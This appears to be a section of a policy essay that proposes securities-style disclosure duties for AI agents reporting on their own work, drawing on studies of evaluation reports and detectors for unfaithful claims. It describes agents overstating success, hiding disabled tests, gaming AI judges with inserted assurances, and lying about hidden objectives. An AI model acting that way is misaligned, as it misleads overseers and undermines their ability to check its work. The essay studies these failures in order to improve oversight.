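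On these tests, a low score is usually the flattering one because it makes the model look safe. Reporting only unaided single attempts would then favor the developer, which could advertise the 47.3% even though someone with better software and more attempts might get 63.7%. McCaslin and colleagues expect the average and the maximum to be the most informative scores in most cases. An overseer likewise has to choose a baseline that suits the decision. Unaided results are appropriate for judging whether an agent can work alone, but not how much harm someone could do with it.

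*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out before the standard. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were fully or partly met by at least one report. No report met the other seven, which included full details of how the developer got the model to perform at its best. The Gemini report compared the model only with other Gemini models. The paper added scores for human experts. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest, although on one test the experts had answered a harder version.

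STREAM assesses only how well a test is reported, so a developer can satisfy it by clearly describing a badly flawed test. It also covers only one kind of test in one field. In Canada, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes more general principles for developers, government agencies and independent evaluators.

### Securities disclosure as a model for AI

Several people have proposed financial disclosure as a model for AI. *One Year Later* (O'Reilly, 2025) suggests "Generally Accepted AI Management Principles". AI companies would agree on standard versions of the measures they already use to run their systems, much as accountants standardized existing business practices after the 1929 crash. Governments would then require regular reports without writing every detail themselves. The AI Disclosures Project, which O'Reilly co-directs, admitted after a year that it had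 made little progress at first because it struggled to find a standard language for such a new technology.

A later proposal from the same project, *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025), relies on existing securities law. It would have public companies report serious AI incidents promptly, as they must report serious cyberattacks within four business days, and describe their AI risks every year. Strauss and colleagues examined 7,856 AI-related filings about company events from November 2022 to September 2025 and found that almost all concerned commercial matters such as licensing deals. OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies, so the proposal would cover them only if Congress also changed the rules on when a company must start reporting publicly.

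Other proposals also concern what companies disclose. The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee voted in December 2025 to recommend guidance on how companies report AI's effects on their business, according to Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft, covers companies' financial and other public reports. NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, collected suggestions that included creating boards to oversee AI auditors, like the one that oversees public companies' auditors.

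None of these proposals appears to apply Regulation G's reconciliation requirement or the Marketing Rule's fixed reporting periods to an AI agent's report on its own work, and no such proposal is easy to find elsewhere.

### The argument for transfer

The argument for giving agents these duties has five premises:

1. The overseer can define a baseline for the task.
2. The records of the work are complete.
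3. Someone can check the report against those records.
4. Misreporting has consequences.
5. Readers use the baseline when they make decisions.

If all five are true, an agent that chooses a flattering number should do little harm, because the reader will also see and use a number the agent did not choose. If any is false, the duties may make reports longer without reducing that harm.

### Can the overseer define a baseline?

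The 60 tests made this easy. Now suppose the overseer asks an agent whether a furniture company should start selling in Brazil. The overseer could count the sources the agent read or the claims it supported with citations, but a report could score well on both measures and still give bad advice.

Even in software, the tests may cover only part of the request. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that combined two sets of changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." A baseline based on those tests would have been 100%, but the agent had uploaded the work to the wrong place, so the proposed change that the user wanted to update was still out of date.

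Yang and colleagues studied real conversations in which a user challenged a claim about the work and the agent then admitted the problem. They classified 339 claims that were false or unsupported by the records. In 69.3% of them, the agent had overstated its success. The most common type, with 110 claims, was reporting something as complete or correct when a required part was missing or still wrong.

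An overseer can reduce this problem by listing the required outcomes before the work starts. For the agent that uploaded to the wrong place, the list would have included "the proposed change contains the new code". Writing the list takes time, so it is more worthwhile for a billing job that an agent repeats every week than for a one-time task.

The baseline also has to exist before anyone sees the results. OpenAI tested o3 on a version of a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. Reed and colleagues report that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. The test's designer later tested both models on a harder version, in which the model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. The designer recommended the harder version only after the o3 report came out, so OpenAI had not departed from a standard. But OpenAI's choice of version hid a real improvement.

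Baselines are still worth using for the tasks that have them, even though some tasks have none. The SEC requires companies to reconcile adjusted earnings to GAAP, even though GAAP has no standard way of counting customers. In AI reports, baselines are possible for many software tasks and other work with countable results, but not for open-ended advice.

### Are the records complete?

An overseer can check an agent's report more thoroughly than an investor can check a company's. Investors can't inspect the payroll records behind a restructuring charge, but an overseer can keep a log of every command an agent ran, with its output, and recalculate the reported 40 of 60. The software that keeps the log has to be outside the agent's control, or the agent could change the evidence.

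Agents' reports contain much less than their logs. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, used an AI model to answer 4,799 questions about an agent's work on 37 coding tasks. It got 92.7% right when it could read the full record, but 52.0% with only the user's instructions and the agent's reports. The gap was still large at the end of the 30 tasks that the agent had fixed (91.9% compared with 57.1%).

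*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) found that agents' reports in 5,851 real sessions mentioned only about one action in eleven. Many of the omitted actions were probably trivial, and a report that listed them all would be no easier to read than the log. But Xu and colleagues looked at a sample of questions that two AI models had both judged relevant to supervising the work. The reports supported 55.3% of the answers, compared with 91.4% for the full record, so some of the missing information was relevant to supervision.

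A complete log of commands can still leave the outcome unknown. Yang and colleagues could not classify 56 of 395 disputed claims because the records did not show the state of the work. *AgentSWE* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output in both development cases, but the log contained only tests of versions that differed from the final file.

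In a case like that, the overseer can run the final file. Checking is harder when the result depends on something that has since changed, such as a website that was working when the agent checked it. For such tasks, the agent or its software has to save evidence at the time.

### Can anyone check the report?

A short program could check every number in the test reconciliation. Sentences are harder. Yang and colleagues built a detector from GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the log, and tested it on 2,356 claims:

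| | Unfaithful claims caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | 87% | 91% |
| GPT-6 Astra with only a simple request to find such claims | 60% | 79% |

In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user scrolls down, but users had to press a "Load more" button. The detector flagged this discrepancy, which the simpler method missed. The detector also wrongly flagged a claim that a command had created a file, because nobody had checked for the file afterwards, although the command normally creates it. The researchers labeled which alarms were correct, and they warn that their labels may share some of the detector's errors.

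Even an imperfect check may save time. In a separate sample of 435 reports, 37% contained at least one unfaithful claim. When users challenged a claim, dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 more user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded time, though half of these cases took less than six minutes.

This detector checks for false and unsupported claims, so it would miss "48 of the 50 enabled tests pass", which is true and supported but omits the number of disabled tests. If a template requires every report to include a line for disabled tests, a program can reject a report without one and check a line that reads "0" against the log.

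Applying the general ban still requires human judgment. McCaslin and colleagues designed STREAM to minimize subjective decisions, but Reed and colleagues found that applying it required some. For most tests, two of the three reviewers judged each criterion separately, then all three met to settle disagreements, sometimes by a vote. An overseer can't do this for every message an agent writes, so checks under the general ban would have to cover only a sample of messages.

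### Does misreporting have consequences?

The SEC can fine a company or make it withdraw a measure. Fines do not deter an agent, so misleading reports need other consequences. An overseer can reject the work or switch to another agent, which gives the developer a reason to improve the agent's reports. Developers can also face legal duties. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point to California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, all of which require private periodic reports.

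Training affects the agent most directly. Yang and colleagues suggest scoring an agent's report separately from its work on the task. For the same piece of work, a developer would compare an exaggerated report, an accurate one and one so cautious that it leaves out real progress. All three would get the same credit for the task, but the accurate report would get the best reporting score. The developer would include the cautious report because an agent penalized only for false claims might learn to write only "Some of the tests pass." Nobody has yet shown that this design makes reports more accurate without reducing the quality of the work.

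Encouraging evidence suggests that training can make models more candid. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes training models to admit factual mistakes in simple question-and-answer exercises, then giving them harder tasks with a hidden harmful objective and questioning them afterwards. The untrained model lied, but the trained models admitted the hidden objective so reliably that questioning them scored 0.98 on a scale where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. They also revealed between 28% and 100% of its details. However, the researchers had instructed the models to pursue these objectives, so the result may not extend to behavior that a model picked up in training.

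OpenAI's work on "confessions", published in December 2025, uses a similar idea. After its main answer, the model writes a separate account of whether it followed its instructions, and training rewards that account only for honesty. This reduces the reward for hiding a shortcut taken in the main answer. A confession could complement a reconciliation by mentioning problems for which the template has no line.

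The main objection to training an agent on a template is that the agent may learn the template's gaps. Suppose an agent makes 100 unfaithful claims and the detector catches 87. If training eliminates only those 87, the detector will find nothing wrong with the agent's reports, although 13 unfaithful claims remain. Training could also push the agent toward more claims of the kind the detector misses. Yang and colleagues warn of this risk and cite a simulator called Qwen-AgentWorld that learned to insert assurances of success into its output. The assurances raised its scores from AI judges without making it more accurate.

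Companies found gaps in the SEC's rules too, and the staff sometimes took years to respond. AI training could exploit a gap much faster, because it can try thousands of reports and reinforce the ones that score well.

A developer can keep some checks out of training and use them only for measurement. If an agent's reports pass the training checks but fail the others, the agent has probably learned the template's gaps. But checks kept out of training can't be used to improve the agent directly, and a developer who fixes every problem they reveal is gradually training on them too.

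Letting separate software run the original tests and fill in the table would be safer. The agent would then only explain those numbers. The SEC can't do this with adjusted earnings, because each company keeps its own records and decides what to exclude. For AI reports, an overseer can often take that choice away from the agent, which is simpler than regulating it. The agent could no longer turn 67% into 96% by choosing what to count, though it could still write code that only appears to pass the tests.

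### Do readers use the baseline?

This premise has the least evidence. A reconciliation helped the nonprofessional investors in Elliott's experiment, but the standard warning about past performance did not change people's decisions. Readers of an agent's report might respond either way.

Xu and colleagues tested several report designs, but with AI models as readers. In one test, they added short mentions of events that the original reports had covered too thinly. This made no detectable difference to the answers. Adding evidence about the same events raised accuracy by 19 percentage points over the mentions alone. The researchers chose the evidence with the correct answers in view, so an ordinary report would probably gain less. Still, the result suggests that "I disabled ten tests" is much less useful than a list of the tests with a reason for each.

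They also added different kinds of summary to the agents' reports and asked about facts that a reader could not easily infer:

| Added summary | Typical length in characters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2% |
| Ordinary | 1,573 | 3% |
| Structured under fixed headings | 3,184 | 28% |
| Targeted at facts that reports often omit | 5,694 | 60% |

The better summaries were also longer. When the researchers shortened the targeted summary to about the length of the ordinary one, its accuracy fell to 11%. In another test, they rewrote whole reports without changing their total length. Ordinary and targeted rewrites raised accuracy almost equally, from 67.2% to 75.5% and 75.7% respectively. A template may therefore help mainly by making agents write more about what went wrong, which overseers have limited time to read.

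Researchers could test this directly by showing programmers the report of 96%, with or without the 67% baseline, and asking whether they would accept the code. They could also vary which number came first, as in the studies of earnings announcements. The experiment should include people who have already read dozens of such reports, because an overseer who usually sees two similar numbers may stop looking at the baseline.

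Some decisions can be made without anyone reading the report. A company could set its software to reject any code with a baseline below 90%, which would block the agent's repair, with its baseline of 67%, however well the agent's message presented the result. But if developers then trained agents to meet that threshold, they would also reward code that recognizes the tests, so someone would still need to inspect a sample of the code.
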